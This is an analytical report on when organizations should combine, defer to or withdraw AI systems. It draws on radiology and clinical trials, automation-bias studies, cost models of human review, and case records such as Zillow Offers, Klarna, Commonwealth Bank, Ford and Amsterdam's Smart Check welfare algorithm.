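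The AI was more accurate than almost two-thirds of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, even though their estimates moved toward the AI's. Seeing the predictions made them more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did make them more accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgment, and they treated its prediction as independent evidence when it was partly based on the same features of the image.

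Suppose half of a group of patients have a disease. A radiologist and an AI each look at one patient's X-ray and estimate an 80% probability of disease, or odds of 4 to 1. If their evidence is independent, the radiologist should multiply the two odds to get 16 to 1, or 94%. If both are reacting to the same shadow, the AI's estimate adds no information, so the probability is still 80% and a radiologist who raises it to 94% is overconfident.

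According to the paper's analysis, treating the AI's advice as independent can make it harmful, but giving it too little weight would not do so by itself. The radiologists also took longer when they saw the AI's predictions. When both accuracy and time were considered, the best policy rarely combined the AI with a radiologist and gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see its prediction.

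The results of the later fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky slightly favored showing people the prediction on the cases left to them. In both experiments, though, the greatest benefit came from choosing the right cases to automate.

Choosing which cases to send to human reviewers is harder when people and AI struggle with the same ones. A team at Radboud University had radiologists read the mammograms an AI was uncertain about, which reduced their workload by 38% without changing detection or recalls. But radiologists also made more mistakes on those mammograms, one of the researchers explained in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* (Allegretto). Sending only uncertain cases to people then saves labor, but improves accuracy less than the AI's uncertainty would suggest.

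### Pairs against the better partner

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better.

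This average is a reason for caution about designs in which a person checks every case. In most of the experiments, a person saw the AI's output on each case and made the final decision. Partial deferral instead gives each case to either the AI or a person, so the average should not count against it in general.

In a trial with 50 physicians, those who had only conventional resources had a median score of 74% on written cases, and those who could also use the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, a difference that may be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The physicians were not treating real patients and had no training in using the model for such cases.

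Later results are somewhat better. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance. It also suggests that physicians may benefit more if they learn how to use such tools, though its own simulated consultations showed signs of overreliance. Better models do not remove the difficulty, because the stronger the AI is, the more a person can worsen its performance.

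### Wrong outputs and missing alerts

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. In one experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 80% to 20%.

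These figures overstate the harm compared with having no AI, because correct suggestions also helped the radiologists. But they directly measure how well people catch errors when they see the machine's answer first. The less experienced readers would have missed the error in most of their checks.

A reviewer can also be misled when the AI flags nothing. Ten readers from the UK's breast screening program examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The experiment was small and included unusually many AI errors, but it tested the situation that matters most when a person is supposed to catch the AI's mistakes.

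Errors are much rarer in practice, which may make people worse at catching them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer whose system is right 99% of the time is in a similar position, so a more accurate system can lead its reviewers to miss a larger share of its errors.

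Training does not reliably solve the problem. In another trial in Sánchez's review, 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received a language model's suggestions with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received suggestions without the errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect without removing it.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an October 2026 simulation, found much less automation bias among doctors with more radiology training, although the sample was small. Physicians also follow wrong advice about as often when they think it comes from a human expert as when they think it comes from AI. A deployer therefore can't avoid the problem just by having a second person make the suggestion.

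Human review seems to work better when outputs are easy to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. In colonoscopy, an AI marks a spot that the doctor can inspect at once. A randomized trial with 685 patients found that using AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found precancerous growths from 40% to 55%. By contrast, a written diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning to check as to produce.

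Relying on an AI may also make people worse at doing the task without it. At four Polish centers, experienced doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centers introduced it and in 22.4% afterward. The study compared only two three-month periods, so other changes could explain the drop. If the effect is real, a deployer that withdraws its system after a year will have a worse human process than it had before.

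### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose that a person checks the outputs of a system that would otherwise take effect. Let m be the share of outputs that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the person corrects, and w the share of correct outputs that the person wrongly changes. If a check costs c and an error costs L, the net gain per checked case is

L × [m × d − (1 − m) × w] − c.

For the insurer, a check costs $6. The system is wrong on 1% of the easy documents and about 14.3% of the difficult ones.

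| Documents | Cost of an error | Errors corrected | Correct outputs changed | Net gain per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | $200 | 100% | 0% | −$4.00 |
| Easy | $2,000 | 100% | 0% | $14.00 |
| Easy | $2,000 | 25% | 0% | −$1.00 |
| Easy | $2,000 | 70% | 0.5% | −$1.90 |
| Difficult | $200 | 25% | 0% | $1.17 |

When an error costs $200, checking the easy documents loses money even if the reviewer is perfect. When an error costs $2,000, whether checking them saves money depends on the reviewer. A reviewer who catches a quarter of the errors still costs more than they save, as does one who catches 70% but spoils one correct output in 200. The difficult documents contain so many errors that even an inattentive reviewer is worth paying.

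The insurer would gain more by hiding the system's answer from its staff for those documents. If the staff decided from scratch and misrouted 3.3%, the highest rate possible without the system making them worse, the gain would be about $16 per document instead of $1.17.

The radiologists' discussion in ScreenTrustCAD worked as a safeguard for similar reasons. It covered only the few mammograms that a reader had flagged, most of the flags were false alarms, and two people could re-examine the image before anyone acted. Double reading of mammograms that an AI rates as low-risk is the opposite case, because it takes thousands of readings to find each cancer.

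A deployer can measure d and w by mixing known outputs, some of them deliberately wrong, into the reviewers' ordinary work and stopping any planted error before it takes effect. Planting errors also makes them more frequent in the work under review, which may keep reviewers more alert. If reviewers miss most of the planted errors, requiring a person to approve every output adds labor and delay while leaving most errors in place.

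## Case records: deployers that withdrew or declined

Many organizations decide whether to automate without a trial of how well people and AI work together. Records of individual cases give some idea of what changes a deployer's mind. News reports described Zillow, Klarna, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and Ford as having reversed their automation. The city of Amsterdam and Europe's aviation regulator each studied a form of automation and decided against it.

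| Case | Task | What happened to the system | Cost that mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zillow, 2021 | Pricing homes to buy and resell | Zillow closed the business | Pricing errors across thousands of homes at once |
| Klarna, 2025 | Customer service chats | Kept, with new human staff | Poor service |
| Commonwealth Bank, 2025 | Customers' phone calls | No withdrawal announced; 45 jobs restored | Labor savings that fell short |
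| Ford, 2026 | Vehicle quality | Kept and retrained | Defects, and the loss of expertise |
| Amsterdam, 2023 | Choosing welfare applications to investigate | Stopped after a pilot | Wrongful investigations |
| European airliners, 2025 | Part of a second pilot's work | Not introduced | Rare fatal accidents |

Of the four companies, only Zillow gave up the automated activity.

### Zillow and the sellers who knew more

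In 2018, Zillow, a US property website, began buying homes directly from their owners. Its Zillow Offers business made quick cash offers based on automated price estimates, then tried to resell the homes at a profit. Sellers avoided a long wait for a buyer.

In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back (Zillow, 2021). It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter, mostly on homes it had not yet bought. In November it announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut a quarter of its staff.

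The write-down comes to about $31,000 for each home bought that quarter. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow was offering investors about 7,000 homes for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each. *Why is Intermediating Houses So Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2022) found that companies of this kind earned a 5% spread between buying and selling, which would be $20,000 on a $400,000 home. Zillow's overpayment was therefore larger than the margin it could normally have expected.

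Pricing errors cost more in this business than their average size suggests, because the owner decides whether to accept the offer. Zhang, Lu and Gui explain in *iBuyer vs Agent* that a fast offer leaves no time for a thorough inspection, so the buyer has to rely on what the owner reports. Owners know about problems such as a damp basement or a noisy neighbor, so they accept offers that are too high and refuse offers that are too low, which economists call adverse selection.

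Suppose the software cannot distinguish between three equally common kinds of home, worth $360,000, $400,000 and $440,000. It values them all at $400,000, which is right on average, and the company offers $385,000, hoping to make $15,000 on each. Owners know what their homes are worth and will take up to $20,000 less for a quick sale, so those with the two cheaper kinds accept and those with the most expensive kind refuse. The homes the company buys are worth $380,000 on average, so it loses an average of $5,000 on each. Lowering the offer to $370,000 doubles the average loss to $10,000 per home, because only the owners of the $360,000 homes accept.

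A test on recorded sales would not reveal one-sided errors, because the estimates are right on average across all homes. The errors become one-sided only when owners can choose which offers to accept.

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, gave a different explanation for closing the home-buying business. He said that home prices had proved far harder to forecast than expected and that expanding the business would make earnings too volatile. ZDNET's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* adds that Zillow found prices too hard to forecast more than six months ahead and that the business needed too much capital.

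An error in forecasting the whole market affects every home at once. If the estimates for 7,000 homes were each typically off by $40,000 and the errors were independent, they would mostly cancel, and the total would typically be off by about $3.3 million. If the market forecast was 10% too high, the total would be off by $280 million. Zillow's loss looks much more like the result of a market-wide error, though adverse selection would also cause many estimates to err in the same direction. The published figures do not separate the two causes.

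Zillow had paused its purchases two weeks before the closure and blamed a labor shortage. This was partly true, since it reported that it lacked the capacity to resell homes fast enough, but a labor shortage would not by itself explain why it had paid too much for them.

Zillow's shareholders and employees bore the loss, while people who had sold it their homes for too much gained. Zillow could not easily have returned to relying on people alone, because careful appraisals would have removed the speed that attracted sellers. According to Stanford's business school, Buchak and colleagues had described this trade-off between speed and accuracy in a working paper in December 2020, almost a year before the closure. They also found that such companies preferred markets where homes sell quickly and automated estimates are accurate. Limiting the business to those markets would have been a form of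 partial deferral.

### Klarna kept its chatbot

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, introduced an AI customer service assistant in early 2024. The assistant handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total, according to CX Dive. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 agents. eMarketer's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans* reports that the company expected it to improve that year's profit by $40 million.

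In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg News that the company was hiring so that customers could always reach a person. He said that Klarna had given cost too much weight and that the result was "lower quality". Many outlets called this a reversal. According to *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* (Mousicos, 2025), Siemiatkowski rejected that description and called it a shift in priorities.

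The record supports him on the main point, because the assistant was still handling two-thirds of inquiries. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that the new employees would work remotely and that Klarna hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand agents it used through outside firms. Klarna was therefore changing which people handled the remaining third of inquiries, while the assistant's share stayed the same.

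Some coverage went beyond the facts. Gizmodo's *Klarna Hiring Back Human Help After Going All In on AI* said that the assistant did the work of "700 really bad agents", which was the writer's own judgment. It also said that Klarna had cut its workforce from 3,800 to 2,000. Finextra's *Klarna rethinks AI customer service push* reported that the workforce had actually fallen from 5,000 to 3,800, and that 2,000 was only the company's ambition.

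Klarna had underestimated the cost of poor service. At 2.3 million chats a month, a gain of $40 million a year is about $1.45 per chat. If one extra chat in 100 went badly enough to lose a customer, the losses would cancel the gain once a customer was worth more than $145. Klarna has not published the figures needed to tell whether this happened. It did report that response times had improved by 82% and repeat issues had fallen by 25% since the launch. Those numbers do not suggest a general decline in service, but the repeat-issue figure does not count customers who gave up and left.

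### Commonwealth Bank overestimated the labor it would save

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia told its staff union that it would cut 90 jobs. It planned to replace 45 of them with an AI voice bot on its customer inquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank told Cyber Daily that automating simple queries would let staff concentrate on complex ones.

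Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* reports that the bank had said the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week, while union members said calls were increasing. The Finance Sector Union's statement, *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, says managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal.

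In August the bank reversed the cuts. It confirmed to reporters that it had been wrong to say it no longer needed the 45 jobs, according to Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*. iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* reports that the bank apologized and let the workers choose to stay, move to another job in the bank or leave. The bank's admission was about staffing, and it did not say that the bot gave customers wrong answers or announce that it would withdraw the bot.

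Even the bank's own figure would hardly have justified the cuts. In a 38-hour week, 45 people work 1,710 hours. Taking 2,000 fewer calls would save that much time only if the average call took 51 minutes. The bank may have counted other savings but has not published them.

A bot that takes the simple calls also saves less labor than its share of calls suggests. If it handles 20 of every 100 calls, and those would have taken a person 2 minutes each while the other 80 take 8 minutes each, it removes 20% of the calls but only about 6% of the work. A bank that then cut its staff by 20% would leave customers waiting much longer.

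The employees bore most of the loss, through weeks of uncertainty about their jobs, and customers probably waited longer on the phone. In the cost formula for partial deferral, the bank got the labor term wrong. It could have avoided this by keeping the jobs until it had measured several months of calls with the bot running.

### Ford hired experts to improve its AI

Ford had come to rely on automated systems to find quality problems in its vehicles. These included 900 AI cameras, which missed defects that experienced engineers caught, according to CBT News' *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality push falls short*. Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said in June 2026 that the company had mistakenly thought giving AI its design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product.

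Ford hired or rehired 350 engineers over three years, according to the text of MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough*, though headlines said only that it had "rehired" them. HRreview's *Ford rehires 350 engineers after AI fails to deliver* reports that many had worked for Ford before and others came from its suppliers. Moore (2026), in *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers to Improve AI, Vehicle Quality*, puts the number of engineers at about 300.

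Politis' *Ford Brings Back Veteran Human Engineers After AI Quality Systems Underdeliver* reports Poon as saying that some of the most experienced engineers had left before Ford could use their knowledge to train its systems. They may have retired or changed jobs, so his reported remarks do not support the claim in FOX 2 Detroit's *Ford AI challenges* that the hiring followed "AI-related layoffs".

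Ford kept its AI, and the engineers now retrain it, teach younger colleagues and look for defects before parts reach the factory. *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the company also expects them to bring large productivity gains from AI. Ford therefore reversed its judgment of how much human expertise the system needed.

Experienced staff can be worth their cost even when they prevent only a small share of defects. Suppose each engineer costs Ford $200,000 a year, or $70 million for all 350. They would cover that cost by preventing a $500 repair on 140,000 vehicles a year. Without them, Ford would pay for many of the repairs, and customers would lose time and sometimes drive unsafe cars.

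The evidence that the engineers improved quality is encouraging but limited. Ford rose from tenth place to become the best mainstream brand in J.D. Power's study of problems in the first 90 days of ownership. But it also set a record for the most recalls in 2025, according to Motor1. These results are compatible because a recall may involve cars that Ford designed years earlier. Neither shows how Ford would have done with the engineers and no AI, or with better AI and fewer engineers.

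Ford could hire experts again because there were still people who had learned the work without the AI. A company that waits until those experts have all retired may be unable to go back to having people do the work.

### Amsterdam's test of a welfare algorithm

In Amsterdam, a caseworker checks each welfare application for irregularities and can send it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The investigation may delay payments. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases.

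In 2019 Amsterdam began developing Smart Check, a model to do the caseworker's first screening of welfare applicants. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it did investigate. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

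The model could not reject anyone. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* describes a procedure in which an enforcement employee checked each flagged application, a colleague investigated it if necessary, and someone from another department made the final decision. The main harm from an error was therefore an unnecessary investigation.

The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and investigators checked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

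| Original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Whether the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants depends on the measure. It was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag them than Dutch applicants, but its flags on non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be right. When the true rate of problems differs between groups, reducing one of these gaps generally widens the other. The city chose to equalize the share of each group that it wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly.

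The city then retrained the model, giving less weight to problem applications from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western one. That removed most of the gap. In internal tests the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers, so in 2023 the city tried it on nearly 1,600 new applications.

| Who did the screening | Groups more likely to be wrongly flagged |
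|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| Original model | Men and non-Dutch nationals |
| Reweighted model before the pilot | Little difference by nationality |
| Reweighted model in the pilot | Women and Dutch nationals |

The bias had moved to the opposite groups. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers did, and its flags were right about as often as theirs. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot with a heavily biased algorithm.

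Part of the new bias may have been due to chance. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. If the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, it would have wrongly flagged 80 men and about 98 women. Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 15% of the time. The pilot's results were reason for concern, but the pilot may have been too small to measure the bias.

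Bias was also a weak reason for preferring caseworkers, because their errors fell more heavily on the same groups. The number of flags was a better reason. Suppose caseworkers flag 7% of 1,600 applications and are wrong half the time. Then 56 people face a needless investigation, compared with 80 if a model flags 10% and is wrong just as often. The pilot version of Smart Check was worse than the caseworkers in this respect, whatever its effect on different groups.

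The city might have been able to fix this problem. More than half of the applications in the training data had merited investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7%. If the model's scores were correct for a group in which half the applications merited investigation, an application scoring at the threshold of 0.56 would have only about a 9% chance of meriting investigation in a group where 7% did. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was probably too low and that the city could easily have raised it. The shift in bias was harder to explain.

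Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. The project had already cost roughly €535,000, including a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte. If another year had cost €500,000 and success would have saved €2.4 million a year for five years, a chance of success of about 4% would have justified it financially. But this calculation leaves out the risk to people who would have been investigated because of a faulty model. More tests without consequences, like the city's first one, would have reduced that risk.

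An advisory council of benefit recipients and their advocates had opposed the project from the start. It argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. A better threshold would not answer that objection. However, Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that ending the pilot meant returning to a process with its own problems. Screening by caseworkers also exposes innocent people to investigation, and the city went back to it without first correcting the biases in that screening.

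### One pilot at the controls

Large airliners need two pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on two ways to reduce that number. Under "extended minimum-crew operations", two pilots would handle takeoff and landing, but one could rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. Under "single-pilot operations", the aircraft would have only one pilot for the whole flight. Either change would reduce airlines' crew costs by leaving more of the work to one pilot and the aircraft's automation.

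*Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, June 2025) concluded that, with current cockpits, the same level of safety with one pilot as with two "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" (quoted in AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research*, 2025). Its concerns included a pilot falling ill, becoming tired or falling asleep, and the loss of a colleague who checks for mistakes. The report reached the same conclusion about leaving one pilot in charge only during the cruise.

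AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) reports on research that found too little evidence that flying with one pilot is as safe as flying with current crews. The research did not establish that it is less safe, so the headline overstates the finding. EASA had required a level of safety "at least equivalent" to that of current crews. The regulator compared the proposal with the human baseline, as a deployer should, and put the burden of proof on those proposing the change.

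The risk of a fatal accident decided the matter. If flights with two pilots have one fatal accident in every 5 million, then by the rule of three it would take 15 million flights with one pilot and no fatal accident to show that the risk was no higher. No research project could collect that many, so the safety case has to rest on an analysis of how accidents could happen.

A second pilot helps most when the two are unlikely to fail together. If a pilot becomes unable to fly on one flight in a million, then about ten of every 10 million single-pilot flights would have nobody to fly them. At 10 million flights a year, with two pilots who fall ill independently, this would happen about once in 100,000 years. The real benefit is smaller because smoke or bad food can affect both pilots, but few other safeguards could reduce the risk as much. If airlines removed the second pilot, they would receive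 the savings, while passengers and people on the ground would bear most of the harm.

Before reconsidering its refusal, EASA wants cockpits that can manage a pilot's workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide automatic backups, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*. An aircraft that could land itself safely if its only pilot collapsed would remove much of the reason for refusing.

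### Reasons for cancelling public systems

Researchers have also collected larger sets of cases. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, of the Data Justice Lab, found 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled, paused or banned. They used interviews, public documents and news reports to identify the reasons, and most cases had more than one:

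| Factor in the decision | Systems (of 61) |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
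| The company withdrew the product | 3 |

Agencies cancelled 31 of the systems after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, and police in some of those places may already have tried the technology.

Outside pressure was common partly because the agencies did not bear most of the losses. Australia's "robodebt" system issued false debt notices to welfare recipients, who had to prove that they did not owe the money. The system ran for nearly four years despite critical reviews, press coverage and lawsuits. A deployer that pays for its own errors has a reason to stop much sooner, as Zillow did.

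The German state of Baden-Württemberg asked independent researchers to review a trial of a system for predicting burglaries and other crimes, then decided not to continue with it.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms, 24 of which had led at least one organization to abandon the system. In a typical campaign, people discovered the system or its harms, gathered evidence, publicized it and confronted the owner. The owner then decided whether to repair the system, abandon it or leave it alone. What followed could include compensation or the sale of the same product elsewhere.

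Owners chose to end most of the abandoned systems, but few explained why in public, and those that did usually mentioned the harms. The study therefore has no count of stated reasons. The researchers also chose cases with plenty of public material, so the 24 successes out of 40 can't be taken as a success rate.

Some systems last longer partly because they are hard to replace or to challenge in court. Owners found it easier to abandon a separate product, such as a chatbot, than a system that other work depended on. When courts ruled against algorithms that set people's care benefits, officials had to rush to build a new process, including training human assessors. Legal challenges were also slow and expensive. Lawyers in Idaho spent 2,000 hours on one challenge and paid experts more than $40,000.

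### What public records miss

Public cases give a distorted picture of why organizations give up on AI. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, compared 91 abandoned systems from a public database of AI incidents with cases that practitioners described in an anonymous survey. The survey produced only 12 abandoned projects, but the reasons were very different:

| Type of reason | Public database (91 systems) | Practitioners (12 projects) |
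|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or protest from people affected | 45 | 6 |
| Legal concerns | 37 | 1 |
| Technical problems, including data and accuracy | 23 | 11 |
| Changing priorities or weak planning | 10 | 8 |
| Lack of money, staff or computing | 4 | 6 |

Ethical concerns appear in 89% of the public cases and a quarter of the private ones. Technical problems appear in a quarter of the public cases and all but one of the private ones. Part of the difference comes from timing, because organizations had already deployed 85% of the systems in the public cases, while most of the private projects ended earlier, before they could harm anyone or attract press coverage.

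Stated reasons can also be incomplete. Critics of Alpaca, a Stanford language model, said it produced misinformation. When Stanford took it offline, a university spokesperson mentioned the cost of maintaining it. In three of the 12 private cases, the organization found it cheaper or easier to pay someone else to develop the tool, so "abandoned" does not always mean that people went on doing the task.

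News coverage also makes failures look more common than they are. If 900 of 1,000 deployments work well and 100 fail, and reporters cover half of the failures but only 1% of the successes, readers will see 50 failures and 9 successes. About 85% of those cases are failures, although the true rate is 10%. Refusals are even harder to find, because a manager who rejects a vendor's proposal rarely announces it. Surveys can find some unpublicized cases, including firms that quietly rehired staff.

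Official records have gaps as well. The Dutch Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as "out of use" but still states that the model can assess applications better than staff and treats groups more equally. The pilot results contradicted the first claim and cast doubt on the second. Accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot. If they did not, the city could not directly compare the model with its staff on those cases.

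Even a complete record could not show what would have happened if the deployer had chosen differently. No one knows whether Smart Check would have outperformed the caseworkers after another year, or how many defects Ford would have had without the new engineers. The losses from a withdrawn system are easy to list, but the savings it might have produced later can only be guessed at.

A deployer that declines can recover some of this information by continuing to run the system on a sample of cases without acting on its outputs. The insurer could run it on 500 documents a month, at a running cost of $100, and compare the results with its clerks' decisions. Amsterdam would find this harder because it learns whether an application has a problem only by investigating it. To count the problems that both caseworkers and the model miss, it would have to investigate a random sample of people neither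 had flagged, most of whom would have done nothing wrong.

Zillow would have learned even less from the method. It could have recorded the price its software would offer for each home and later compared it with the sale price, but it would not have known which owners would have accepted. Zillow had to make real offers to measure the cost of those acceptances, but it could have limited the loss by making far fewer offers until it knew how the resales turned out.

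## Surveys and written procedures: how organizations say they decide

Surveys include organizations that quietly adopted AI, limited it or never considered it, and so never make the news. They record the reasons people give but contain little evidence that organizations compared the costs of errors, review and rare large losses before deciding.

### How much freedom deployed agents get

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build AI agents, systems that carry out a task in several steps. They received 306 responses between July and October 2025, mainly through developer events and professional networks, and analyzed the 86 that described systems in use or in a pilot. They also interviewed 20 teams. The researchers came from Berkeley, Stanford, IBM and elsewhere, and their funders included Google, Amazon and other companies that sell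 AI.

One question asked how many steps an agent can take before it needs a user's input. Of the 60 people who answered, 47% said four or fewer, and 68% said no more than ten. The number of steps doesn't measure coverage, because an agent that stops for approval after its ninth step may have sent a wrong payment at its third. In the interviews, six teams said they let their agents read data but not change anything, and three said they had them work in an isolated copy of the real system. These limits reduce the harm an error can do, but not how often errors happen.

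The study also reports that 74% of 31 respondents named human evaluation as a method that gave them confidence in their system's quality. The human methods listed included expert review and trying to make the system fail, so the figure is not the share of outputs that people check. Some of the interviewed teams practiced partial deferral. A second model scored each answer, and experts received the low-scoring answers plus a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Without that sample, a team would not notice errors in high-scoring answers.

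Only 39% of respondents had compared their agent with a solution that did not use agents, such as ordinary software or people doing the work. Another 26% said no alternative existed. The remaining 35% or so said alternatives might exist but they had not formally compared them. These percentages match 12, 8 and 11 answers out of 31, so they are rough. Of those who had made the comparison, 83% (probably 10 of 12) would choose the agent.

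Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no set of test tasks with known answers and relied on live comparisons, user feedback and monitoring rather than a pilot's headline accuracy. Some teams could not learn the consequences of errors quickly. For example, a team whose agent handled insurance approvals found out about mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays for patients.

The sample leans toward the researchers' contacts. It contains only systems that reached a pilot or went live, so it cannot show why anyone declined to automate. Pan and colleagues present the results as a description of practice, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The interviewed teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, which are well behind current ones, and the step limits may have loosened since.

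### Why firms say they do not use AI

Statistical offices survey much larger samples, but they ask about AI in general. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) describes a supplement to a US Census Bureau survey that ran from November 2025 to February 2026. Roughly 117,000 of the approximately 1.2 million businesses sampled responded. About 18% used AI in at least one business function. Two-thirds of the users said that AI only supported people's tasks, without replacing any or creating new ones.

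The reasons for not using AI depend heavily on who gets the question:

| Survey | Firms asked | Most common reason | AI not applicable or not useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, North Carolina results, 2025–2026 | Those with no plans to use AI in the next six months | Not applicable to the business (63%) | 63% |
| Eurostat, 2025 | Non-users that had considered AI | Lack of expertise (70%) | 18% |
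| European Central Bank, December 2025 | Non-users and light or moderate users | Lack of AI skills (25%) | 16% |

The North Carolina figures come from Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*, which found that the state closely tracks the country. Only about 7% of these firms mentioned cost. Many of them had probably never looked for a task to automate, so their answers don't reflect a decision to decline one.

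Eurostat's question comes closer to such a decision. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, explains that the percentages cover only firms with at least 10 workers that had considered AI and did not use it. That group made up 11.1% of the firms in the survey's scope. Firms could give several reasons, and besides a lack of expertise, 54% of the group cited unclear legal consequences and 53% cited data protection. Euronews (2026) instead used all businesses as the base and reported that about 2% consider AI not useful.

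*Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, analyzes responses to a European Central Bank survey from about 6,000 firms in 12 countries. Only 9% said that AI's costs exceeded its expected benefits, while 19% mentioned incompatible systems and 13% distrusted AI's results. The six published shares add up to about 100%, which suggests that each firm gave one main reason. If so, a firm that lacked skilled staff and also expected a loss would be counted under only one of those reasons.

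The wording of the cost option matters too. In a survey by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, 40% of small and medium-sized firms called maintenance costs a barrier, according to The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up*. A firm can find maintenance expensive and still expect to gain overall. A firm may also report a "lack of expertise" when the obstacle is cost. For example, it might say that it lacks the skills if hiring an expert would cost $300,000 a year and save $200,000.

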